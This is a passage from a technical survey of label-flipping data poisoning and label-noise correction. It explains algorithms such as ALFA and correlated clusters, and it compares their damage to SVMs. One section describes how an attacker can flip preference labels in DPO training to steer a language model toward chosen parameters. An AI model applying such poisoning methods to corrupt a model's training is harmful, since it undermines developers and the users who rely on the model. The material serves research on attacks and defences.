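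Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler correction that weights errors in the two classes differently. Suppose users report 10% of legitimate mail as spam and label 2% of spam as legitimate. A message that is equally likely to be spam or legitimate then has a 54% chance of being labeled "spam". The filter should therefore classify a message as spam only if its chance of that label is above 54%. The developer can set this threshold by giving examples labeled "spam" a weight of 0.46 and the others 0.54. Natarajan and colleagues prove that an SVM with suitable class weights tolerates this kind of noise.

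### Correction with a noise matrix

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the correction to many classes. It describes the noise by a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. For two classes with flip rates of 20%, the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

Backward correction multiplies the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T. For two classes, this gives the formula of Natarajan and colleagues. Forward correction changes the predictions instead of the loss. If the network gives a message a 90% probability of being spam, the probability that it is labeled spam is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and training compares this probability with the label in the training data. Forward correction has a weaker guarantee, which covers only the best classifier rather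 than the loss of every classifier. It also assumes a sufficiently expressive network and a loss from a certain family, which includes cross-entropy.

Forward correction usually did better in practice. In CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, Patrini and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in several classes to a similar class, such as "truck" to "automobile". On clean test labels, a 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy with plain cross-entropy, 74.3% with backward correction and 87.6% with forward correction.

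Those figures assume that the developer knows T. To estimate it, Patrini and colleagues use "perfect examples", inputs that belong to a class with certainty. At a perfect example of class i, the probabilities of the noisy labels are exactly row i of T. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they find the input that the network assigns to it most confidently and use the network's output for that input as their estimate of that class's row of T. They then train again with the correction. With the estimated matrix, forward correction reached 77.6% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise level, it reached 15.9%, compared with 68.4% with the true matrix and 17.1% without correction.

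Newer work still needs such assumptions. If 60% of the labels on a certain kind of message are "spam", the messages may all be spam with 40% of labels flipped, or 60% of them may be spam with no flips. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that the data don't determine the noise rates without further structural assumptions, even if the noise depends only on the class. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) gives guarantees for an estimate of T, but assumes class-conditional noise in which correct labels are more likely than each kind of error.

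Knowing T exactly may not be enough for a large network either. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a network able to memorize its training set can minimize the forward-corrected loss by predicting each noisy label with certainty, just as it would without the correction. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about the best classifier on unlimited data.

### Two hundred flips in one region

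All these corrections assume that every example of a class is equally likely to have a flipped label. Suppose a mail provider has 1,000 training messages, half of them spam. One mailing list supplied 200 of the messages, and half of those are spam too. An attacker flips those 200 labels and no others. The flip rate is then 20% in each class, so a provider who knows the true rates will use the corrected loss worked out above.

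Each spam message on the mailing list now has the label "legitimate". For such a message, a score of 2, which is right, has a corrected hinge loss of 4, and a score of −2, which is wrong, has a corrected loss of −1. Without the correction, the losses would be 3 and 0, so the correction widens the gap in favor of the wrong answer from 3 to 5. A classifier flexible enough to treat the list separately will learn to reverse every answer there and will err on 20% of all mail.

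Forward correction fails as well. If the network gives one of these spam messages a probability p of being spam, the predicted probability of the label "legitimate" is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. A symmetric loss also fails, because every label on the list is wrong. Estimating T doesn't help, because the labels are perfectly consistent both on the list and off it. A network that models them well will assign a probability near 1 to the most typical inputs in each class, so the estimated flip rates will be near zero and the correction will do almost nothing.

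Random flips at the same rate would leave about 160 of the 200 labels on the list correct, and the correction would work. If the classifier averages over similar messages, the attacker needs only 51 flips among the 100 spam messages and 51 among the 100 legitimate ones, because the classifier learns the wrong answers once wrong labels form a majority. With all 200 flips, the attacker could create such majorities over almost 400 messages and push the error close to the 2η limit of 40%.

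### When flip rates vary with the input

Some guarantees still hold under instance-dependent noise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) considers two classes and a flip probability that varies with the input but not with the true class. If this probability stays below one half everywhere, as under Massart noise, and the model is rich enough, a method that approaches the best possible error on noisy labels also approaches the best possible error on clean ones. The excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times the excess on noisy labels, where ρ is the highest flip probability. This factor is 5 for ρ = 40% and 50 for ρ = 49%.

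If the flip probability also depends on the true class, a common condition requires the two rates to add up to less than one at every input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) adopts it so that the label stays informative at each input, not just on average. On the attacked mailing list both rates are 100%, so they add up to two and the condition fails. The condition can hold even when most labels in one class are wrong. For example, if 60% of spam labels flip and no legitimate ones do, the sum is 0.6. A learner needs to know the rates to correct for these flips.

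Ghosh and colleagues prove a result for symmetric losses that doesn't need a rich model. The flip rate may vary between inputs as long as it stays below (K − 1)/K at every input and all wrong classes are equally likely, but some classifier in the model must achieve a clean loss of exactly zero. If the lowest clean loss is r instead, the classifier trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most r/(1 − Kη/(K − 1)), where η is now the highest flip rate at any input. With two classes and a highest rate of 40%, this bound is five times r. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still assumes that each input has one certain correct label, which excludes messages that some recipients would call spam and others wouldn't.

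When label noise depends on the input, loss correction needs a separate noise matrix T(x) for each input, which is much harder to estimate than a single matrix. *MIND* (2026) notes that the data do not determine T(x) without extra constraints. Its proof assumes that the noise is a mixture of a few error patterns, and that each pattern acts alone on some inputs where correct labels still outweigh each kind of error. An attacker has no reason to leave such inputs. Methods that estimate a single matrix do badly on input-dependent noise even without an attacker. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that they performed much worse under this noise than under uniform noise.

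Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, allow noise that reverses the majority label in some places. At each input, they take the ratio of how strongly the noisy labels favor the right class to how strongly the true labels do. For a message that is certainly spam, with 20% of labels flipped, this ratio is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. They set it to zero where the noisy majority is wrong, as on the mailing list. If such places may make up a share ε of the data, no learner trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For the mailing list, with ε = 20% and two classes, the limit is 10%. A learner could reach this limit by guessing at random on messages from the list, but only if it could identify them.

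Zhu and colleagues also prove that a learner that ignores the noise and minimizes its errors on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data. So in the worst case, no robust loss or correction can do much better than no defence. Im and Grigas (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, with a lower limit proportional to the average noise rate. They argue that a learner needs some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data to get below this limit.

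## Algorithms that choose which labels to flip

The attacker on the mailing list knew in advance which 200 labels to flip. In most training sets no such group stands out, so an attacker has to search for a damaging combination, and there are too many to try them all. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert abandoned a search through the 7.5 × 10³⁰ ways of flipping 20 labels out of 300. A machine that trained and tested a million SVMs per second would need more than 10¹⁷ years to finish it. Much smaller searches are also impractical. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) study which data points to remove rather than relabel, but the number of possible sets is calculated the same way. They calculate that at one microsecond per set, going through every choice of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days, and every choice of 11 would take 4.5 years.

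Practical algorithms therefore estimate the effect of retraining instead of trying every set of flips. They differ mainly in how much of the retraining they take into account. Unless noted otherwise, each one needs the training set with its true labels, the developer's training algorithm and settings, and the budget L.

### Flips that are weak alone and strong together

The simplest method is to measure the damage from each flip on its own and choose the L most damaging flips. This would work if the damage from a set of flips equaled the sum of their individual damages, but it often doesn't.

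Suppose a mail provider has ten training messages. Three are copies of one newsletter, and the other seven have nothing in common with it or with each other. The SVM has one feature for each of these eight kinds of message, no offset b, and C = 1. Training then gives each kind a score of +1 or −1, whichever matches the majority of its labels. Future mail has the same mix, so the newsletter makes up 30% of it.

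Flipping the label of one newsletter copy has no effect because the other two copies still form a majority, while flipping one of the other seven labels makes the filter err on 10% of mail. An attacker with a budget of two who chooses labels by these single-flip results would flip two of those seven and cause 20% error, but flipping two newsletter copies would cause 30%. In a larger set of 1,000 messages, with 99 copies of the newsletter and a budget of 50, choosing labels this way would cause 5% error, whereas flipping 50 newsletter copies would cause 9.9%, close to the 2η limit of 10%.

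*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) uses the term amplification for a set of points whose joint effect far exceeds the sum of their individual effects. The opposite is cancellation, where adding a point to a set makes its effect smaller. Konrad and Kuschnig give an exact formula for these interactions when someone removes points from a least-squares fit with one slope. Removing a set S changes the slope by

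(sum of xr over S) / (sum of x² over the remaining points),

where r is a point's distance from the fitted line, measured along y. Each removal shrinks the denominator, so later removals count for more.

In the six-point example, the effects of label flips on w added up because flips don't change the inputs, and therefore don't change the denominator. In an SVM, the effects generally don't add up, because retraining changes the weights of the support vectors.

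### Sorting by distance from the boundary

Two simple rules choose labels without accounting for retraining. Both require only training one SVM on the true labels and sorting the training points by their distance from its boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖. Nearest-first flips the L closest points, much as a careless labeler might get the hard cases wrong. Farthest-first flips the L most distant points, which Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compare to a malicious labeler who gives wrong answers to easy questions.

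Farthest-first has some logic behind it, since a flip far from the boundary adds more hinge loss than a flip near it. In the six-point example it picks −3 and 3, the best pair. But distance carries no information about direction. Suppose the boundary is the vertical axis, two positive points lie at (3, 5) and (3, −5), and a negative one lies at (−3, −5). All three are at distance 3. If the flipped points receive the maximum weight C, flipping the two positive points adds

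−C(3, 5) − C(3, −5) = −C(6, 0)

to w. The vertical parts cancel. Flipping (3, 5) and (−3, −5) instead adds

−C(3, 5) + C(−3, −5) = −C(6, 10),

which also turns the boundary. Retraining will adjust the other weights in response, but the second pair starts with a much larger pull. On the ten messages, both rules are useless, because every message is equally far from the boundary.

### Flips that pull in one direction

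The method of Biggio and colleagues looks for flips that turn the boundary the same way. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, who reuse it, describe the steps. The attacker trains an SVM on the true labels, draws a random hyperplane, and gives each training point the score

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ.

Here αᵢ is the point's weight in the SVM, and sᵢ is yᵢf(xᵢ), which is large when the SVM classifies the point correctly by a wide margin. qᵢ is the same quantity for the random hyperplane. The attacker divides sᵢ and qᵢ by their respective largest values in the training set, then flips the labels of the L points with the lowest scores and retrains. After N trials, each with a new hyperplane, he keeps the set of flips that caused the highest test error.

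The first two terms favor confidently classified points that are not yet support vectors but probably will be after a flip. The third term coordinates the flips. If the random hyperplane scores a point by its vertical coordinate, q is 5 for both the positive point (3, 5) and the negative point (−3, −5), but −5 for the positive point (3, −5). The method therefore tends to select the first two points together, and flipping them rotates the boundary.

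Xiao, Biggio and colleagues recommend 0.1 for both β₁ and β₂, so the score depends mostly on the weight αᵢ. This happens to help with the ten messages, because the three newsletter copies share a total weight of 1, while each of the other messages has a weight of 1. The copies will therefore normally get the lowest scores, and the method finds the best pair.

The attack takes N + 1 training runs and a labeled test set. The scores all come from the original SVM and the random hyperplane, so the attack accounts for retraining only by trial and error. With hundreds of features, few random hyperplanes will point in a direction that does much damage, and the attacker tests only one set of flips for each.

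### ALFA

ALFA, the attack of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, puts the developer's reaction into its objective. Let the old classifier be the SVM trained on the true labels and the new classifier the one trained on the flipped labels. ALFA looks for flipped labels that minimize

(new classifier's loss on the flipped labels) − (old classifier's loss on the flipped labels).

Both losses include the SVM's penalty on the size of w. The first part favors labels that the new classifier can fit, because the developer will train it to minimize the loss on the flipped data. The second part favors labels that the old classifier fits badly, and on its own it would lead to farthest-first. If the new classifier fits the same labels well that the old one fits badly, the two must disagree, and the new one should do badly on the true labels.

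To turn this into a problem that standard software can solve, ALFA duplicates the dataset. Each of the n examples appears once with its true label and once with the opposite label. A variable qᵢ is 1 if copy i is in the training set and 0 if not, and exactly one copy of each example must be in. With ξᵢ for the old classifier's hinge loss on copy i and εᵢ for the new classifier's, the task is to minimize

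½‖w‖² + C Σ qᵢ(εᵢ − ξᵢ)

over the new classifier and the choices qᵢ together, with at most L flipped copies in the set. Choosing whole numbers for qᵢ is hard in general, so ALFA allows any value between 0 and 1 and alternates between two easier problems:

1. Keep the new classifier fixed and find the best qᵢ. This is a linear program.
2. Keep the qᵢ fixed and train the new classifier. This is a quadratic program, in effect SVM training with weighted examples.

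When the values settle, ALFA flips the L labels whose flipped copies have the highest qᵢ.

If all flips cost the same, the linear program reduces to sorting the points by how much each flip changes the objective. Let s be yf(x), and let h(s) be a point's hinge loss with its label flipped minus its loss with the true label. Then h(s) is 2s for s between −1 and 1, s + 1 above that range and s − 1 below it. If s is the point's value under the old classifier and t its value under the new one, flipping it changes the objective by C(h(t) − h(s)). ALFA therefore flips the points whose h has fallen most. With C = 1, flipping a point that falls from 3 to −1 changes the objective by −6. Flipping a point that falls from 5 to 4 changes it by only −1, although farthest-first would have chosen that point first.

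ALFA has no new classifier in the first round, so it sets that classifier's losses to zero, which makes the first choice the same as farthest-first among correctly classified points. Later rounds revise that choice based on how the SVM changed. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that this usually takes 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 examples. The final step of their printed procedure has a mistake in its stopping rule, which, read literally, lets the loop flip every label. The 2015 version flips the top L labels instead.

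Neither step can raise the objective, so the process settles. However, it may settle on a set of flips that can be improved only by changing both the flips and the classifier together. The objective can also be misleading. For the ten messages, its value for each kind of pair is as follows.

| Flipped labels | True labels misclassified | Hinge loss on true labels | ALFA's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
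| Two newsletter copies | 3 of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Two other messages | 2 of 10 | 4 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 of 10 | 2 | 2 |

ALFA minimizes the value in the last column, so even a perfect search would choose the second row. When the attacker flips two newsletter copies, the third keeps its true label. The new classifier misclassifies this copy, which adds 2 to its loss on the flipped dataset. The added loss makes the set score worse under ALFA, even though the attacker benefits from getting the third copy misclassified without flipping its label.

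### Softened labels, angles and clusters

The 2015 paper by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues adds three attacks. Two of them, alfa-cr and correlated clusters, are designed to directly maximize the classifier's loss or error on the true labels.

Alfa-cr lets each label take any value in a range instead of only +1 or −1. It then uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves all the labels a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Finding this direction requires calculating how the SVM's weights and offset would respond to a tiny change in the labels. If every point is assumed to stay in its current group (outside the margin, on its edge, or past it), the response can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The attacker retrains the SVM after each step because points do change groups.

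The attacker also has to convert the soft labels back to class labels. He divides the N steps into L blocks. After block p, he takes the best soft labels found so far, flips the p labels that have moved farthest from their true values, and continues from there. Because he ranks all the labels again each time, he can undo an earlier flip. The attack takes about N rounds of training, though each round can start from the previous solution. Besides the usual inputs, he has to choose N, the step size and the range of the soft labels.

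The gradient describes only the effect of tiny label changes, but a flip from +1 to −1 is a large change. For a point well outside the margin, the gradient is zero. For example, a spam message with score 3 stays outside the margin until its label has shrunk from 1 to 1/3, and the SVM doesn't change until then. Alfa-cr can therefore start only with labels that already influence the SVM. It changes a distant point's label only if other changes first bring that point to the margin, even though flipping that label might do a lot of damage.

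Alfa-tilt generates its sets of flips with the random hyperplanes of Biggio and colleagues, but keeps the set that turns the boundary most instead of measuring the test error. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues justify this with an earlier result that links an SVM's robustness to this angle, assuming the data are spread uniformly. If w is the old weight vector and w′ the new one, the printed formula tells the attacker to maximize

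⟨w′, w⟩ / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the boundary has not turned. The cosine is 0.98 for a turn of 10 degrees and 0.5 for a turn of 60 degrees, so a program that followed the formula would keep the weaker attack. The goal described in the text is clearly a larger angle, which requires minimizing the cosine. The algorithm listing also maximizes it, so anyone reproducing the attack should check whether their code maximizes or minimizes the cosine.

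This again takes N + 1 training runs, but the attacker doesn't need a test set. He can miss the best set of labels to flip for the same reasons as before, and also because the angle doesn't capture all the damage. Changing the offset b moves the boundary without turning it, so the cosine stays at 1 even though a whole class can end up on the wrong side.

Correlated clusters drops the formulas and retrains. It starts with M random single flips, each the seed of a cluster. For each cluster, it tries a random sample of changes, on average L of them, where a change flips one more label or reverses an earlier flip. For every change it trains an SVM and counts the errors on the true labels. It then repeats the following steps N times:

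- make the best change found so far, which creates a new cluster;
- if the cluster has more than L flips, reverse the one whose reversal leaves the most damage;
- try a random sample of changes to the new cluster, and discard the worst cluster.

It returns the most damaging cluster it found. This takes roughly (M + N)(L + 1) training runs, plus more whenever a cluster exceeds the budget. With 10 clusters, 200 rounds and 20 flips, that is at least 4,400 runs. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found it the strongest of their attacks on several datasets, but much slower than the others.

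Because each cluster starts at random, the method can continue past a first flip that does no damage. On the ten messages with a budget of two, a cluster has a 30% chance of starting with a newsletter copy and then a 36% chance of trying at least one of the other two. With ten clusters, the chance of finding the best pair in the initial round is about 68%. The method is less likely to succeed when a group needs many flips before any damage appears. A cluster that has flipped 10 of 99 newsletter copies looks no better than one that has flipped none, and the method will probably discard it.

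### Retraining for every candidate

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a greedy method for choosing which labels to flip. The attacker tries flipping each training label separately, retraining the classifier each time and measuring its average loss on a separate validation set with correct labels. He keeps the flip that raises this loss most, then repeats the search over the remaining labels until the budget runs out. The method works with any classifier he can retrain, though Paudice and colleagues use a linear one with the hinge loss.

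For 20 flips among 100 examples, it takes

100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810

training runs. For 20 flips among 300 examples it takes 5,810, which is tiny next to 7.5 × 10³⁰. But the number grows with the size of the dataset times the budget, and each run also takes longer on more data. Choosing 1,500 flips among 50,000 labels would take about 74 million runs. Paudice and colleagues trained on only 100 examples per dataset.

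The paper's abstract describes the attacks as "optimal", but according to the text, the method may be suboptimal. It computes the exact effect of the next flip but does not account for later ones. On the ten messages, it first flips one of the seven unrelated labels, because flipping a newsletter copy adds no loss. It then flips another for the same reason and ends at 20% error. A larger budget would not change these two flips, because the method never reverses a flip.

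Konrad and Kuschnig give a similar example for removing points from a regression. The best way to remove three of their five points is to remove the three leftmost, which makes the fitted line flat. The point with the largest individual effect is not among these three, so a greedy search, which removes that point first, cannot find the best set.

An attacker can avoid most of the retraining by estimating each flip's effect. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) uses influence functions, which approximate how the trained parameters would change if some labels changed. The calculation uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the current solution, so the model needs training only once. The goal is to find a small set of labels whose change reverses one given prediction, which is narrower than the goal of a general attack. Influence functions are local approximations,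 and Konrad and Kuschnig warn that they remain inaccurate for very influential points and for sets of points. The approximation therefore tends to be worst for the sets an attacker most wants to find.

### Attacks on an unknown model

All the attacks above assume that the attacker knows how the developer will train the model. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who knows the training data but not the type of model. The attacker computes the flips against a substitute model and hopes that they also damage the developer's model.

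The attacker first chooses a target weight vector w* that he wants the developer's classifier to resemble. To cause errors in general, he trains w* on the dataset with every label reversed. To get particular messages through a spam filter, he trains it on those messages with the labels he wants them to receive. Because w* represents the bad classifier he wants, the attack then flips labels to maximize the cosine of the angle between w* and the weight vector that the stand-in learns from the flipped data.

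The algorithm, projected gradient ascent, gives each label a number zᵢ between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the attacker wants to flip it. Starting from random values, it repeats three steps:

1. Move the zᵢ in the direction that increases the cosine.
2. Bring them back between 0 and 1 and scale down their sum if it exceeds the budget.
3. Flip the labels with the highest zᵢ, within the budget, and retrain the stand-in.

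The first step requires calculating how w depends on each label. Zhao and colleagues treat the weights αᵢ in the sum w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ as constants, so a small change in label i changes w by αᵢxᵢ times that amount. This ignores how retraining alters the weights, an effect that alfa-cr is designed to predict. If the stand-in is an SVM, a point with zero weight also has zero gradient, however much damage its flip would do. This second problem doesn't arise in logistic regression, where every point has some weight.

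Retraining after every step corrects some of these errors, and so does restarting from other random values. Zhao and colleagues report the best of 50 runs. At 100 steps per run, this would require training about 5,000 classifiers, but they are linear, and fast software exists for training them. They found that the method scales much better than ALFA, whose two optimization problems both grow with the dataset.

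The flips can do less damage than intended because the search stops at a local optimum, because the cosine measures errors imperfectly, or because the real model responds differently from the stand-in. In the tests, flips chosen against linear stand-ins generally carried over to other models better than flips chosen against nonlinear ones.

### When the effects of flips add up

For some models, an attacker can choose the best flips by sorting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues analyze a case where flipping a training label changes the gap between two classes' scores on a given test input by a fixed amount. The attacker ranks the labels by that amount and flips from the top until the gap closes. This takes the fewest possible flips, because the top-ranked labels change the gap at least as much as any other set of the same size.

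Logistic regression has a similar property during training. If t = yf(x), the loss is ln(1 + e^(−t)) with the true label and ln(1 + e^t) with the flipped label, so flipping the label adds exactly t to the loss. For a linear classifier, a flip therefore adds the fixed vector yx to the gradient of the total loss, whatever the current weights and whatever other labels the attacker flips.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes an attack on a model during training. The attacker controls the labels of part of the data, sees the model's parameters, and can choose new flips in every round. The goal in each round is to make the gradient computed from the flipped labels point as little as possible in the direction of the honest gradient. Each flip contributes separately to this goal, so the attacker computes the contribution of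 every possible wrong label, ranks the examples by their most harmful wrong label, and flips the highest-ranked examples. This requires no retraining, and with several classes it also selects the wrong class for each example.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that the rule is optimal for a single round when the developer averages the contributions of all examples. They don't prove that the best choice in each round leads to the worst final model, and they leave the search for globally optimal flips to future work. The attacker also has more power than in the standard threat model, where he must choose all the flips before training begins.

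Two papers from 2026 apply the same additivity to that harder problem. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer a rater preferred. Flipping a label swaps the preferred and rejected answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, in its setting, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The attacker first picks the parameters he wants training to produce. Because the loss is strongly convex, training will end at those parameters exactly when the gradient there is zero. So he needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to the negative of the gradient under the true labels at those parameters.

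This means the attacker doesn't have to guess the effect of retraining, but still has to find the right combination of vectors. The six-point example has one parameter, so the two flips had to match only one number. With thousands of parameters, the flips have to match thousands of numbers at once, and often no set does so exactly. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) therefore builds the set greedily. At each step it picks the flip whose vector is best aligned with the remaining shift, subtracts that vector from the shift, and continues until the remainder is small enough or the budget is used up. If the budget is too small to reach the target, it also tries targets partway between the starting parameters and the original target. Like the method of Paudice and colleagues, it never undoes a flip it has chosen.

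## Experiments comparing random and chosen flips

To measure what an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip, researchers apply random and chosen flips to separate copies of the same training set, retrain the same classifier on each copy, and compare the errors on test examples with true labels. The most complete comparisons are of SVMs. Several newer experiments on other models include only one kind of flip, so they can't measure this gain directly.

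### Flips needed to bring an SVM to 50% error

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared random flips with nearest-first, farthest-first and ALFA on ten public datasets. From each dataset they drew 200 training examples, half from each class, and 800 test examples. They recorded what share of the training labels each method had to flip before the test error reached 50%, the error rate of guessing, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. They attacked SVMs with linear and radial basis function (RBF) kernels, all with the regularization parameter C set to 1. An RBF kernel lets the boundary curve around small groups of examples. The table gives the average percentage of labels flipped.

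| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, farthest-first | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, farthest-first | RBF, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| connect-4 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
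| gisette | 47.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| seismic | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

With the RBF kernel, an attacker flipping labels at random needed 1.9 to 3.5 times as many flips to reach 50% error as one using ALFA. On a9a, random flipping took 63 flips and ALFA took 24. On seismic, random flipping took 48 and ALFA took about 15. Much of this advantage comes from sorting alone, as the farthest-first attack does, which beat random flipping on all ten datasets. On connect-4, the share of labels that had to be flipped was 18.5% at random, 8.7% with farthest-first, and 5.3% with ALFA.

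The gap is smaller with the linear kernel. On nine datasets, random flipping needed 1.2 to 2.4 times as many flips as ALFA. ALFA had no clear advantage over farthest-first, which needed fewer flips on four datasets, more on five and the same number on gisette. The paper's text states that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other methods with both kernels, but the linear-kernel results contradict this.

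On dna with the linear kernel, random flips needed slightly fewer labels than ALFA (42.5% against 44.2%). The difference is three or four labels, and it disappears with 300 training examples (43.5% against 43.2%). Both figures are close to 50%, the rate at which random flips remove all information from the labels of two equally common classes, so an attacker who controls over 40% of the labels gains little by choosing which ones to flip.

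Nearest-first, which the table omits, needed more flips than random on every dataset with both kernels. On the letter dataset with the linear kernel, it had to flip 82.6% of the labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute this to the SVM's tolerance of violations near the boundary. Random label errors therefore do more harm than those of a labeler who errs mainly on hard cases, but less than an attacker can do.

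The RBF kernel made the SVMs more vulnerable to both random and chosen flips. The paper's explanation is that training examples lie farther apart in the space this kernel maps them to, so each flip moves the boundary more. But C was the same for every dataset, so some of the vulnerability may come from poorly chosen settings.

### Clean error and training-set size

Counting the flips needed to reach 50% error makes an attack look stronger when the classifier was already poor. On covtype with the RBF kernel and 100 training examples, an average of only 2.5 random flips was enough, far fewer than a good classifier would need. In the published plots for 200 examples, the error with this kernel on covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1 stays above 35% at every budget, including zero, so the attacker had to add less than 15 percentage points. ALFA's figure of 2.2% on covtype is therefore poor evidence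 that four or five flips can ruin an SVM that works well.

High clean error reduces the number of labels that must be flipped to reach the target error, whether the flips are random or chosen. It therefore distorts the comparison between the methods less than it distorts the count for each method. On dna, gisette and satimage, where the plotted RBF error starts lowest, random flipping still needed 1.9 to 2.4 times as many flipped labels as ALFA.

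For seismic with the RBF kernel, the share of labels that had to be flipped rose with the size of the training set. ALFA needed to flip 4.3% of the labels with 100 training examples, 7.4% with 200 and 9.6% with 300. That is about 4, 15 and 29 flips, so tripling the data required nearly seven times as many flips. The share for random flips rose from 11.0% to 24.0% and then 29.3%, and remained about three times as large as ALFA's. With the linear kernel, the shares changed little. These results don't show what would happen to a spam filter trained on millions of messages.

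Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested the effect of training set size over a wider range, though the two attacks they used also modify the inputs. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and kept poisoned data at 3% of the training set. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew. The researchers warn that experiments on small subsets can therefore overstate an attack's effectiveness, and can also hide that the attack would take too long to run on the full dataset.

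### Tuned SVMs

In their 2015 study, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues removed one of these doubts by tuning each SVM with cross-validation. They used 500 training examples from each of five datasets. The best C ranged from 0.0078 for dna with a linear kernel to 64 for ijcnn1 with an RBF kernel, so a fixed value of 1 would have suited few of the SVMs. C caps the weight of every training example, so at 0.0078 each flipped label has very little influence.

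The gap remained after tuning. With 20% of the labels flipped, ALFA, alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters came close to 50% error on most of the datasets, while random, nearest-first and farthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. Poor tuning therefore can't fully explain the 2012 results. But the study uses a single tuned C for each dataset and kernel at every budget. A real developer would tune on the corrupted labels and might choose different settings.

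Farthest-first again did well against linear SVMs, but it was not very effective with the RBF kernel, where it had clearly beaten random flips in 2012. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest that flips far from the boundary may generally not affect non-linear SVMs. The 2012 results don't fit that explanation, and the new kernel settings may be responsible for the difference. No optimized attack was best in every case. Correlated clusters raised the error to almost 50% on dna and seismic with the RBF kernel, while ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as well on acoustic and ijcnn1.

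The same paper includes a test on artificial data with a parabolic boundary. The correlated clusters attack flipped 20 of 200 labels and raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. For comparison, the researchers drew ten random sets of flips and kept the most damaging one, so the gap to a single random set would on average be larger than the one they measured.

Paudice and colleagues ran their greedy attack on a linear classifier trained on 100 examples and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 6.0 on the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on the Spambase email dataset. They report no results for random flips, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from choosing which labels to flip.

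A multiplier also depends on the clean error, but in the opposite way from the 50% mark. Suppose an attack adds ten percentage points to the error. A classifier with a clean error of 2% now has six times that error, yet still does much better than guessing. A classifier with a clean error of 40% has an error only a quarter higher, but it has reached 50%. Either classifier could appear more fragile, depending on the measure. Reporting the clean error and the error at several budgets would avoid the problem.

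All of these attackers fully knew the training data and the developer's settings. Paudice and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in practice but useful for studying the worst case. Random flips require none of this information, but an attacker who has to guess some of it may gain less from choosing which labels to flip.

### Larger datasets and other models

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested random flips on 8,000 training images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They replaced each selected label with a random wrong class. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

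| Classifier | MNIST, no flips | MNIST, 20% flipped | Fashion-MNIST, no flips | Fashion-MNIST, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Linear SVM | 84.0 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Random forest | 94.8 | 94.0 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

The linear models lost five to seven points and the random forest less than one. The researchers used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, the linear SVM did slightly worse with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%.

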